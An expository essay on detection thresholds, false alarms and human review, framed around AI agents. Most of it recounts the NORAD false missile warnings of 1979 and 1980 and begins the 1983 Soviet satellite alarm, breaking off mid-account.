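# False alarms and AI agents that act on detected conditions

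## Detection thresholds, false alarms and the always/never problem

Many machines follow a conditional trigger, a rule that starts an action once a stated condition appears to hold. A smoke alarm sounds when smoke reaches its sensor, an air-defence battery fires when its radar tracks something that looks like a missile, and security software cuts a computer off from its network when the computer behaves as if an intruder were using it. AI agents (AI systems that use tools to take actions over several steps) now work under similar rules. Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before an agent acts, how long it should wait for a person, and what it may do without asking.

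Nuclear-armed states have had to answer those questions since the 1950s for weapons whose use is irreversible, and much of the vocabulary comes from those states. The arithmetic is from signal detection theory, which radar researchers and psychologists developed to distinguish signals from noise.

### From sensor to action

A conditional trigger has four parts: a sensor, a threshold, a decision and an action. The sensor measures something, such as the heat of a rocket's exhaust or the number of files a program encrypts in a minute. The threshold turns the measurement into a yes or a no. Either a person or another rule can decide what action to take on a yes. Simple devices combine the threshold and the decision, so a smoke alarm sounds once the smoke is thick enough. Nuclear warning systems place officers between the two to check whether the yes is true.

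Thresholds are needed because evidence comes in degrees, while most actions are either taken or not. *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) starts from this point. Swets, Dawes and Monahan give examples such as a doctor examining an ambiguous spot on a breast X-ray and a technician unsure whether ultrasound readings indicate a crack in an aeroplane's wing. The spot may look somewhat like a tumour, but the patient either has a biopsy or does not.

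*Beyond detection rate*, a paper on why attention flags during long watches, describes the standard model of detection. Each reading falls on a line that represents the strength of the evidence. Readings scatter around a low value when nothing is there, because every sensor picks up some noise, and around a higher value when the event is real. The two sets of readings overlap, and the threshold is a point on the line. A reading above it counts as a detection, which is a hit if the event is real and a false alarm if it is not. A reading below it is a miss if the event is real and a correct rejection if it is not.

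Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms, because readings in the overlap look alike whatever caused them. Only a better sensor, one that moves the two distributions further apart, reduces both errors at once. Researchers therefore measure sensitivity and the threshold separately, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in units of their spread. The threshold is a choice that depends on the payoffs. A sentry will challenge a fainter noise in wartime than in peacetime, even though his hearing is the same.

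Take a detector that catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. If both clouds have the familiar bell shape and equal spread, its d′ is about 5.4, which is very good. Moving its threshold by one unit of spread in either direction has these effects:

| Threshold | Real events missed | False alarms per million checks |
|---|---|---|
| One unit lower | 0.04% | about 18,300 |
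| Original setting | 1% | about 1,000 |
| One unit higher | 9% | about 22 |

The sensor is the same in every row. At the higher setting, it misses nine times as many events but gives about 46 times fewer false alarms. Whether the higher setting is better depends on two things the sensor doesn't measure: how often the event happens and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Why one alarm is seldom enough

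The base rate is the share of all checks on which the condition holds. Suppose the base rate is one in a million and the detector is at its original setting. A billion checks will then include 1,000 real events, and the detector will catch 990 of them. It will also give a false alarm on 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 checks, which is 999,999 false alarms. So only 990 of roughly 1,001,000 alarms are real, or about one in 1,000.

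Odds make it easy to add further evidence. Before any alarm, the odds that the event is real are 1 to 999,999. The alarm's likelihood ratio is 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001), meaning that an alarm is 990 times as likely when the event is real as when it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

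- One alarm: 990 ÷ 999,999 = 0.00099, a probability of about 0.1%.
- Two independent alarms: 990 × 990 ÷ 999,999 = 0.98, a probability of about 49.5%.
- Three independent alarms: 990 × 990 × 990 ÷ 999,999 = 970, a probability of about 99.9%.

A single alarm is almost certainly false. A second alarm raises the chance that the event is real to about even, and a third makes it nearly certain. Silence is also evidence, because a detector is about 100 times as likely to stay silent when nothing is happening as when the event is real. If one detector sounds an alarm and another stays silent, the chance that the event is real is only about one in 100,000.

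All of this holds only if the detectors are independent. If they read the same faulty feed, three alarms can provide no more evidence than one, because they share a common-cause failure.

Raising the threshold by one unit also helps. A single alarm is then real about one time in 25, but the detector misses 9% of real events. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who write about how far social and moral values should affect scientific inference, conclude that setting a threshold properly requires base-rate information. An intrusion detector with the same settings can be trustworthy on a network that is attacked daily and nearly useless on one that is rarely attacked.

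### When the evidence is good enough to act

Let p be the probability that the condition holds. Acting when it does not hold causes a loss F. Holding back when it does hold causes a loss M, where M counts only the harm that acting would have averted. Someone who acts faces an expected loss of (1 − p)F, and someone who holds back faces an expected loss of pM. Acting is the better bet when

pM > (1 − p)F,

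which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

In odds, the rule is p/(1 − p) > F/M. If the two losses are equal, the probability has to exceed 50%, and two alarms from the detector above leave it just short of that. If the action is to disconnect a laptop, a mistake might lose its owner an hour's work, while a missed intrusion might lose the company 10,000 hours. The threshold is then about 0.01%, and a single alarm raises the probability to ten times that, although the alarm is almost certainly false. If a wrongful action is a hundred times as bad as the harm it might prevent, the threshold is 99%, and it takes three alarms to exceed it.

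M is easy to overstate. Missiles launched on warning of a nuclear attack do not stop the warheads already in flight, so M should include the loss of a city only if launching would save it.

Doctors have used a version of this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds a third option to the simple rule, which is to test first. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test in between, where the information is worth the test's risks. Anyone who sets a trigger can also consider waiting for more evidence, weighing its value against any harm from the delay.

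A security team can estimate these numbers for the laptop because intrusions and false alarms are common enough to investigate and count. By contrast, Guerra (2024) notes in *Modernizing Arms Control* that real-world data on nuclear strikes are scarce or nonexistent, so developers of AI for nuclear command have to rely on simulations and substitute data. Nobody has measured how reliably a warning system detects a full nuclear attack, because none has ever happened. The base rate is also poorly known. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe significant uncertainty about both the likelihood of nuclear war and the destruction it would cause.

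A long record with no real events sets only an upper limit on the base rate. After n independent checks, the usual 95% confidence limit allows any base rate from zero to about 3/n. The remaining uncertainty can greatly change how likely an alarm is to be real. With a base rate of one in a million, two independent alarms from the detector above give a 49.5% probability of a real event. The same two alarms give 91% if the base rate is one in 100,000, and 9% if it is one in ten million. An officer could know the equipment perfectly and still not know which of these base rates applied.

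A different problem arises when a loss is so catastrophic that people may treat it as infinite. If M is the destruction of a country and is set to infinity, F/(F + M) falls to zero and any alarm justifies a launch. If F is a nuclear war begun by mistake and is set to infinity, the threshold rises to one and no evidence is enough. If both are infinite, the fraction is undefined. Large finite values make the formula usable, but the threshold then depends on the ratio of F to M, and people who disagree about nuclear deterrence are unlikely to agree on that ratio. Anyone who proposes a threshold still assumes a value for the ratio, knowingly or not.

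### The always/never problem

Nuclear planners have usually said that a weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. Most steps that help with one of these demands hurt the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver set out this conflict in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, and scholars now call it the always/never problem or dilemma.

Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes two ways leaders can handle this trade-off. They can give lower-level commanders, in advance, the ability to use nuclear weapons. This speeds up the response to an attack, but an unwanted launch becomes more likely because fewer people stand between the weapon and its use. Leaders can instead insist on close central oversight, which guards against unwanted use but slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed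 to an enemy who strikes first or kills the leadership. Arceneaux and Feaver, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), argue that a state can mix such measures but cannot escape the trade-off.

Specialists call the two sides of the problem positive and negative control. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, defines positive control as the features and procedures that let nuclear forces fire when the proper authority commands it, and negative control as the features that inhibit their use otherwise. The best-known negative control is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into the warhead. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, points out that these locks can only be relied on to delay unauthorised use, since someone with enough time might bypass one. Narang also considers what happens when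 an attack cuts off the central command's communications or kills the people in it. A force that leans towards negative control fails safe, meaning its weapons stay locked, while one that leans towards positive control "fails deadly", meaning whoever holds the weapons can still use them.

The same conflict affects the hardware. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter on how the United States keeps its warheads safe, describes two kinds of electrical part. A stronglink is a switch that blocks the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. Each weapon has two, and for one of them a person must enter the pattern, which the weapon may not store. A weaklink must be intact for the weapon to detonate, and engineers design it to break early in a fire or crash, before the stronglink can fail, so that the damaged weapon becomes inoperable. Each weaklink is therefore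 another part that must survive for the weapon to work when its use is properly ordered. Designers also leave some safety features out of some warheads for the sake of performance. For instance, an explosive that resists accidental ignition is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind.

The "never" requirement is that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before the arming signals arrive may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident. Nobody can check odds as small as one in a billion by trial, so the figure has to rest on analysis of the parts and on their independence, much as the three-alarm calculation did.

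Less is known about the "always" side. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry out every step in time. It also grades the radio links from airborne command posts to missile silos, counting 99% connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything under 96% as unacceptable. But the services do not combine the crew figure with the reliability of the weapons, and Hayes concludes that the overall probability of positive control is unknown. Because the exercises behind these figures take place in peacetime, he suspects the figures overstate the system's reliability.

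Locks and crew drills concern what happens after an order, so they do nothing about an order that is genuine but mistaken. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the codes will be valid and every negative control will open as designed. This is why the false warnings at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, were so alarming in 1979 and 1980. Avin and Amadae take account of this problem when they restate the always/never problem as a security policy for a computer system. In their version, authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and to launch one, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. Under a conditional trigger with no person in between, detection replaces the order, so a single threshold governs both misses, which are failures of "always", and false alarms, which are failures of "never".

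Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, doubt that the always/never problem applies to cyber defence as it does to nuclear weapons, because cyberattacks do not threaten a nation's existence and the United States tolerates minor ones every day. That seems right, though incomplete. "Always" and "never" describe errors that nobody will accept at any rate. Where people can tolerate some of each kind of error, the F/(F + M) rule is a better guide.

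### Where the person stands

A person may control whether a system acts once a detection crosses the threshold. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it in time. If that person is asleep, overloaded or cut off, a system with a human in the loop does nothing, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. Putting a human in the loop therefore tends to add misses, and moving the human onto the loop tends to add false alarms that nobody catches.

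Pre-delegated authority is permission given in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again. Feaver and Geers describe its nuclear form, in which a president specifies beforehand when and how commanders may use the weapons. Such permission works only if the commander already holds everything needed to issue a launch order that looks legitimate. A lock whose code only the president holds would therefore defeat the purpose, so protection against misuse depends on the commander's integrity. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation strengthens "always" but weakens both "never" and firm civilian control, a third demand they add to Feaver's two.

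A person who reviews alarms is in effect another detector, so the same odds calculation applies. Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of real alarms and rejects 90% of false ones. The reviewer's approval then has a likelihood ratio of 9.9, which raises the chance that an alarm is real from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. An agent that acts on every approved alarm will still take about 100 wrongful actions for every justified one.

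Real reviewers may do worse, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and overlook evidence against it. Johnson suggests that this bias arises when people assume that a machine's output rests on hard science, assume that the machine works at a speed and complexity beyond them, or fear that it will outsmart them. A reviewer who approves every alarm has a likelihood ratio of one, so the approval takes time and adds no information, however senior the reviewer.

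People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when fewer than one bag in a hundred did. Someone watching for a one-in-a-million event may go a whole career without seeing one, and so have no practice at recognising it when it happens.

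## The NORAD false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Between January 1979 and June 1980, the officers who watched for a Soviet missile attack on North America held 3,850 formal conferences, about seven a day, about odd readings from satellites and radars or changes to the equipment. Nearly all of these were routine. In the alarms of 9 November 1979 and of 3 and 6 June 1980, however, NORAD's computers displayed hundreds or thousands of missiles that no sensor had detected.

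Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the system worked and how it failed.

### From a launch to a conference

Infrared satellites would detect a missile first, by the heat of its burning motor, which was compared with recordings of earlier Soviet launches. Ground radars would then pick up the missile itself, within minutes if a submarine had fired it and several minutes later if it was an intercontinental missile. The radars served as a check on the satellites, because something that only looked hot from space would give them nothing to track. There was little time for checking, though, because an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine's missile takes less time and might destroy the command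 posts before any other missiles landed.

Four command posts received the warning information. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, had one in Nebraska. The other two were the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent its conclusions to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore see some raw sensor data as well as NORAD's analysis.

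When something looked threatening or unclear, the posts conferred at one of three levels. A missile display conference brought in the duty officers and ended once NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it set off early steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

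| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The satellites needed a low detection threshold because missing a launch could be disastrous, but this led to false alarms because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Officers handled these alarms through the conferences. Each level required more evidence than the one below and allowed a more serious response, so a doubtful reading usually took a few officers a few minutes to resolve.

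Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the 4 a.m. call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the radar had reported the launch with high confidence, and that under the rules the duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union test-fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the projected landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

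The other two conferences began with false data from inside the system. Only six such incidents are known from those 18 months, and two of them reached the second level, compared with two of the roughly 147 sensor readings that looked threatening. The true proportion for false data may be lower, because NORAD kept no records of such faults before June 1980, although its staff guessed that they happened only two or three times a year. The conferences seem to have been good at sorting out ambiguous readings, which officers handled every day, but worse at stopping false data that looked like finished analysis.

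### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for a test got into the live warning system. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and the computers passed the warning on automatically. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that it was false and began the procedures for a mass attack, while an officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, but without the president or the defense secretary, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

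Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the episode to Carter in a memorandum filed at the White House with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the missiles on the screen. The officers concluded in under six minutes that the attack was false.

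Other accounts differ. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's assessment, possibly because it measures from or to a different point. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had a department to defend, but his version is probably more accurate, because he was writing in secret to a president who could check it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO allies that the fighters took off because of an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan later found that there had been no such alert.

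The cause of the 1979 false warning is unclear, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

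Brown assured Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the system as real, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). In the first case, a radar's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one and reported it to NORAD while a general was monitoring the test. NORAD spotted the error at once. The test data may have entered by a different route than in November, but if so, the rule covered less than Brown had promised.

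### The telephone call to Brzezinski

Former CIA director Robert Gates published the best-known story about the November 1979 warning in 1996 and said he heard it from Brzezinski. In his account, Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then calls back to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife because he expects everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski plans to call Carter, Odom calls again to say that the other warning systems show nothing and that someone has put exercise tapes into the computer.

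In 2012 the National Security Archive accepted Gates's story of the call to Brzezinski as an account of 9 November, but parts of it fit other nights better. The exercise tapes belong to November, but the hour and the jump from a few hundred missiles to more than two thousand resemble 3 June 1980. Odom was on that night's call too, and the National Security Archive quotes him calling it "eerie". He had also been on the four o'clock call of October 1979. Brown's memorandum mentions no call to Brzezinski, and it describes officers doubting the attack within a minute, which leaves little time for three conversations and a growing count. Brzezinski may well have had a terrifying call on some night, but Gates's details look like a blend of two or three incidents, remembered years later.

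### 3 and 6 June 1980

The first sign of the June false warnings came on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the alternate post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody took any alert action, and NORAD's technicians began to investigate.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces, has pieced together the next alarm from the declassified papers on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. His timeline for 3 June takes its minutes mostly from a NORAD officer's chronology, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, and its hour from the Senate report:

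| Time | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC sees 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 | SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC's screen clears | NORAD reports all clear; crews stop their engines and stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC sees 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
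| 2:37 | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Shortly afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles appear, all of which have already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 2:49 | | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
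| 2:54 | | NORAD formally rates its confidence in an attack as "no" |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ends, and a minute later so does SAC's alert |

The national airborne command post also taxied into position. By then the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the defense secretary, and a watch officer kept the aircraft on the ground.

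Only Hart and Goldwater mention SAC's first telephone call to NORAD. They also put the Pacific take-off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, whereas by Budura's times it came three minutes before the formal "no". The accounts differ more on how long the alarm lasted. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each June alarm lasted about three minutes. The officers took roughly that long to recognise the error, but on 3 June the false numbers kept coming and the response went on for half an hour.

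At 2:49, the duty officer brought in more senior people for no obvious reason, since NORAD had called the data false nine minutes earlier. Hart and Goldwater explain that he or she wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, and it is hard to disagree. If that was the aim, it backfired, because moving to the higher level triggered further protective measures. An aircraft took off over the Pacific and stayed up for several hours.

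NORAD returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate post's showed 2,020. Two minutes later, SAC's crews were again on their way to their aircraft and the Pentagon had convened a missile display conference. NORAD answered "no" after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. False numbers continued to appear for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

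*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June. This appears to be a mistake, because Odom wrote that day, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the alarm had stayed below the level of such a conference.

### What gave the error away

NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the minicomputer that prepared them had begun to fail, and it replaced zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. Podvig notes that this does not explain every figure, since neither 6 nor 9,000 contains a 2. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles, and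 NORAD's staff had no display of the messages they were sending.

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that they had disbelieved the warnings for three reasons. First, the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Second, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and on 3 June they included 220 missiles that had supposedly landed, which officers in the Pentagon had good reason to doubt. Third, the command posts saw different numbers.

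That last clue depended on how the chip happened to fail. The false figures at all three outlying posts came from the same minicomputer, which made this a common-cause failure. If the chip had written the same number in the same place each time, all three posts would have shown the same false figures.

The November 1979 warning had come closer to that case. The false data depicted a scripted attack, looked plausible, and appeared at NORAD as well as at the other posts. The anomalies Brown described to Carter were that the satellites and radars showed no attack. Direct lines from the sensors were the only safeguard that worked in every incident, because they bypassed the part that had failed.

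### Why the crews started their engines again

By 6 June everyone involved knew that the system had just produced a false warning of an attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter of 7 June, says that NORAD had installed a program to catch a repeat, but that it did not recognise the new error in time. SAC's duty officer also had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of an attack, whether or not anyone believed it.

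Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained the reasoning to Carter a week later. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, where incoming missiles could destroy them, and their crews had only minutes to get away. Brown thought the bombers therefore had to react to any warning, however unlikely. The reaction was mild, since crews often practised it and could switch the engines off again.

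This is the F/(F + M) rule with a very small F. Starting engines by mistake wastes some fuel and a night's sleep, while failing to start them in a real attack could lose much of the bomber force. Even a very low threshold requires some evidence, though. Once the chip was known to be faulty, a large number on that display was almost as likely without an attack as with one, so it barely changed the odds. The sensor readings were on the same boards as the false numbers, and checking them took seconds. Podvig also finds it hard to justify SAC's 13-minute wait to stand down after the conference had ended.

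F was also somewhat larger than it looked. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

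### The repairs

NORAD and the Pentagon changed both the equipment and the rules:

- The line-checking message got a new format with no missile counts in it. If NORAD's equipment now sent a message with such counts, an alarm would sound in its command post.
- NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending to the other posts, and new programs compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
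- SAC's duty officer now had, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. Budura describes the rule more strictly: SAC would not act until NORAD rated its confidence medium or high, or until direct sensor data arrived.
- The command posts kept a secure telephone line open so that one could quickly tell the others that a display was false.
- NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software while engineers worked on the main one.
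- The Air Force built a separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million, so that nobody would need to run simulated attacks on the live system.

The Pentagon went over its interim warning procedures with the commands on 13 June, but their substance is still blacked out in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), which was declassified in January 2025.

The new message format is the neatest of these repairs, because chips will always fail occasionally and a failed one can no longer turn a line check into a false report of 200 missiles. GAO likewise treated the chip as a small part of the problem, and blamed faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. False reports continued, however, as GAO told Congress in 1985. In 1986 GAO found that NORAD's computers and those of the other posts still did not process and display data identically. Differing figures had helped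 to expose the error in June 1980, but in a real attack they might have caused confusion.

### How dangerous were the alarms?

Hart and Goldwater were firm that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. The machines produced false information, people recognised it, and nobody did anything irrevocable. Senior civilians and officers would have had to make many more decisions before a bomber with its engines running left for the Soviet Union. Brown told Carter there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer data. Bartholomew compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in a decision to retaliate. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had reported seven earlier false alarms since 1960, and NORAD had rated its confidence in an attack as "no" every time.

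Brown was more worried in private than his draft lines for the press suggested. In his memorandum of 7 June, the Department of Defense paper on the failed repair, he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He wanted to be "brutally honest internally" and to fix the faults with as little publicity as possible. He still believed that the human safeguards would hold.

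In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan argues that the organisation kept failing to learn. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the false warnings were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, but officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator. He treats the warnings as "normal accidents", failures to be expected from time to time in any system with many closely connected parts. The same alarms might have had worse consequences if they had occurred during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, thought that planning to launch under attack had weakened the older safeguard of confirming an attack first.

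Podvig criticizes the people handling the warning for giving a great deal of weight to a screen of random numbers and working through their checklists, even though they had sensor data showing no attack. He suggests it might have helped if the checklist had let them record that they did not trust the display and did not know why it was behaving that way. A human in the loop is a weak safeguard if the procedure does not allow for that judgement.

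Hart and Goldwater worried about the same checklists for a different reason. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and they asked whether the posts could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Podvig sees a danger in this question too. An officer who expects an enemy to send confusing data has reason not to treat oddities like those that exposed the June errors as signs of a false alarm. Training officers not to miss such an attack could make a false alarm harder to dismiss.

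The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* points out that a real launch might have coincided with the false one, because the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. If tests fell at random, the chance of one during a particular 33-minute alarm was only about one in 290, and most tests did not look threatening. A false alarm during a crisis is more worrying, because crises last for days or weeks, both sides move their forces, and officers have better reasons to believe a warning.

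The good record is also too short to prove much. If officers had a one-in-five chance of wrongly calling in the president at each threat assessment conference, they would still have a 41% chance of getting through four conferences without doing so. Hart and Goldwater were right about what happened in June 1980, and a launch was very unlikely because the sensors had detected nothing. But Brown claimed more than anyone could know when he said there was "no chance", particularly after his assurance about test data had held for less than four months and the first June repair had lasted three days. Sagan and Podvig better explain why the alarms went as far as they did.

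After the second June alarm, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission because the military should not review the problem alone. He also wanted forces and communications that could survive an attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his choosing and not in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". More time would help with every kind of false alarm, including unforeseen ones.

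### Keeping assessment apart from response

Hart and Goldwater also disliked the way the Air Force managed its warning system. SAC maintained the sensors, a communications command ran the computers and links, another command developed new equipment, and NORAD interpreted the results. The senators wanted one commander to manage all these resources, and SAC was an obvious candidate. But they advised keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding.

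Their reason was that both jobs would have to be done at a moment of extreme tension and required different kinds of judgement. Nobody they interviewed disagreed, but they admitted that there had been little or no formal study of the question and described the conclusion as intuitive.

The threshold rule somewhat supports the intuition, because the assessor estimates the probability of an attack and the responder weighs the losses. On 3 June SAC did both for its own bombers. It had good reason to want a low threshold, and someone in that position may start to treat weak evidence as strong. NORAD had no bombers to lose, and it reported within about three minutes that there was no attack.

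Under the rule Budura describes, SAC based its precautions on NORAD's confidence rating or on data directly from the sensors. Waiting for NORAD alone would have been risky, because the first missiles of a real attack might have destroyed its command post.

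## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the computers were wrong, and data from working satellites and radars showed the error. On 26 September 1983 the false report came from a Soviet satellite, and no other sensor could yet be used to disprove it. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, and many people have since credited him with preventing a nuclear war. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a real rocket but did not know what it was. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights.

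### How the satellites looked for missiles

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". Like the American satellites, each carried an infrared sensor. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), the sensors could detect a burning missile motor against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The designers therefore chose long, narrow orbits that rose to nearly 40,000 km over northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields appeared near the edge of the Earth's disc, so a rising missile would pass that edge and stand out against black space. Each satellite had this view for only about six hours a day. The system needed at least four satellites to watch around the clock, and the full design had nine.

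The low angle also helped to keep out sunlight reflected by clouds and snow, because the reflection had to cross a long stretch of air. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the sensors used wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, which would have dimmed the reflections further. The same air hides a missile until it has climbed at least 10 km, so the designers gave up about a minute of warning, out of roughly half an hour, to get fewer false alarms.

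Forden and colleagues found that on that September night the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was in line with the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun. Near the autumn equinox, high clouds in that position can reflect sunlight like a mirror, far more brightly than they scatter it, and there is little air above them to dim it. As one cloud after another caught the sun, the computer's count of launches rose to five. The clouds' role is an informed guess. Podvig blames software that could not handle reflections of the sun, which is compatible with the cloud explanation because better software would have rejected the reflections.

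Engineers later rewrote the program. From 1984 the Soviet Union also kept a warning satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic. It viewed the missile fields from a different angle, so a reflection that dazzled one satellite would be unlikely to dazzle the other.

### What Petrov saw

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel in charge of the shift at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received Oko's data. His fullest early account is in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999). Just after midnight, an alarm went off and a red panel showed that a missile had been launched. The system then reported more launches, five in all. According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get on with their work.

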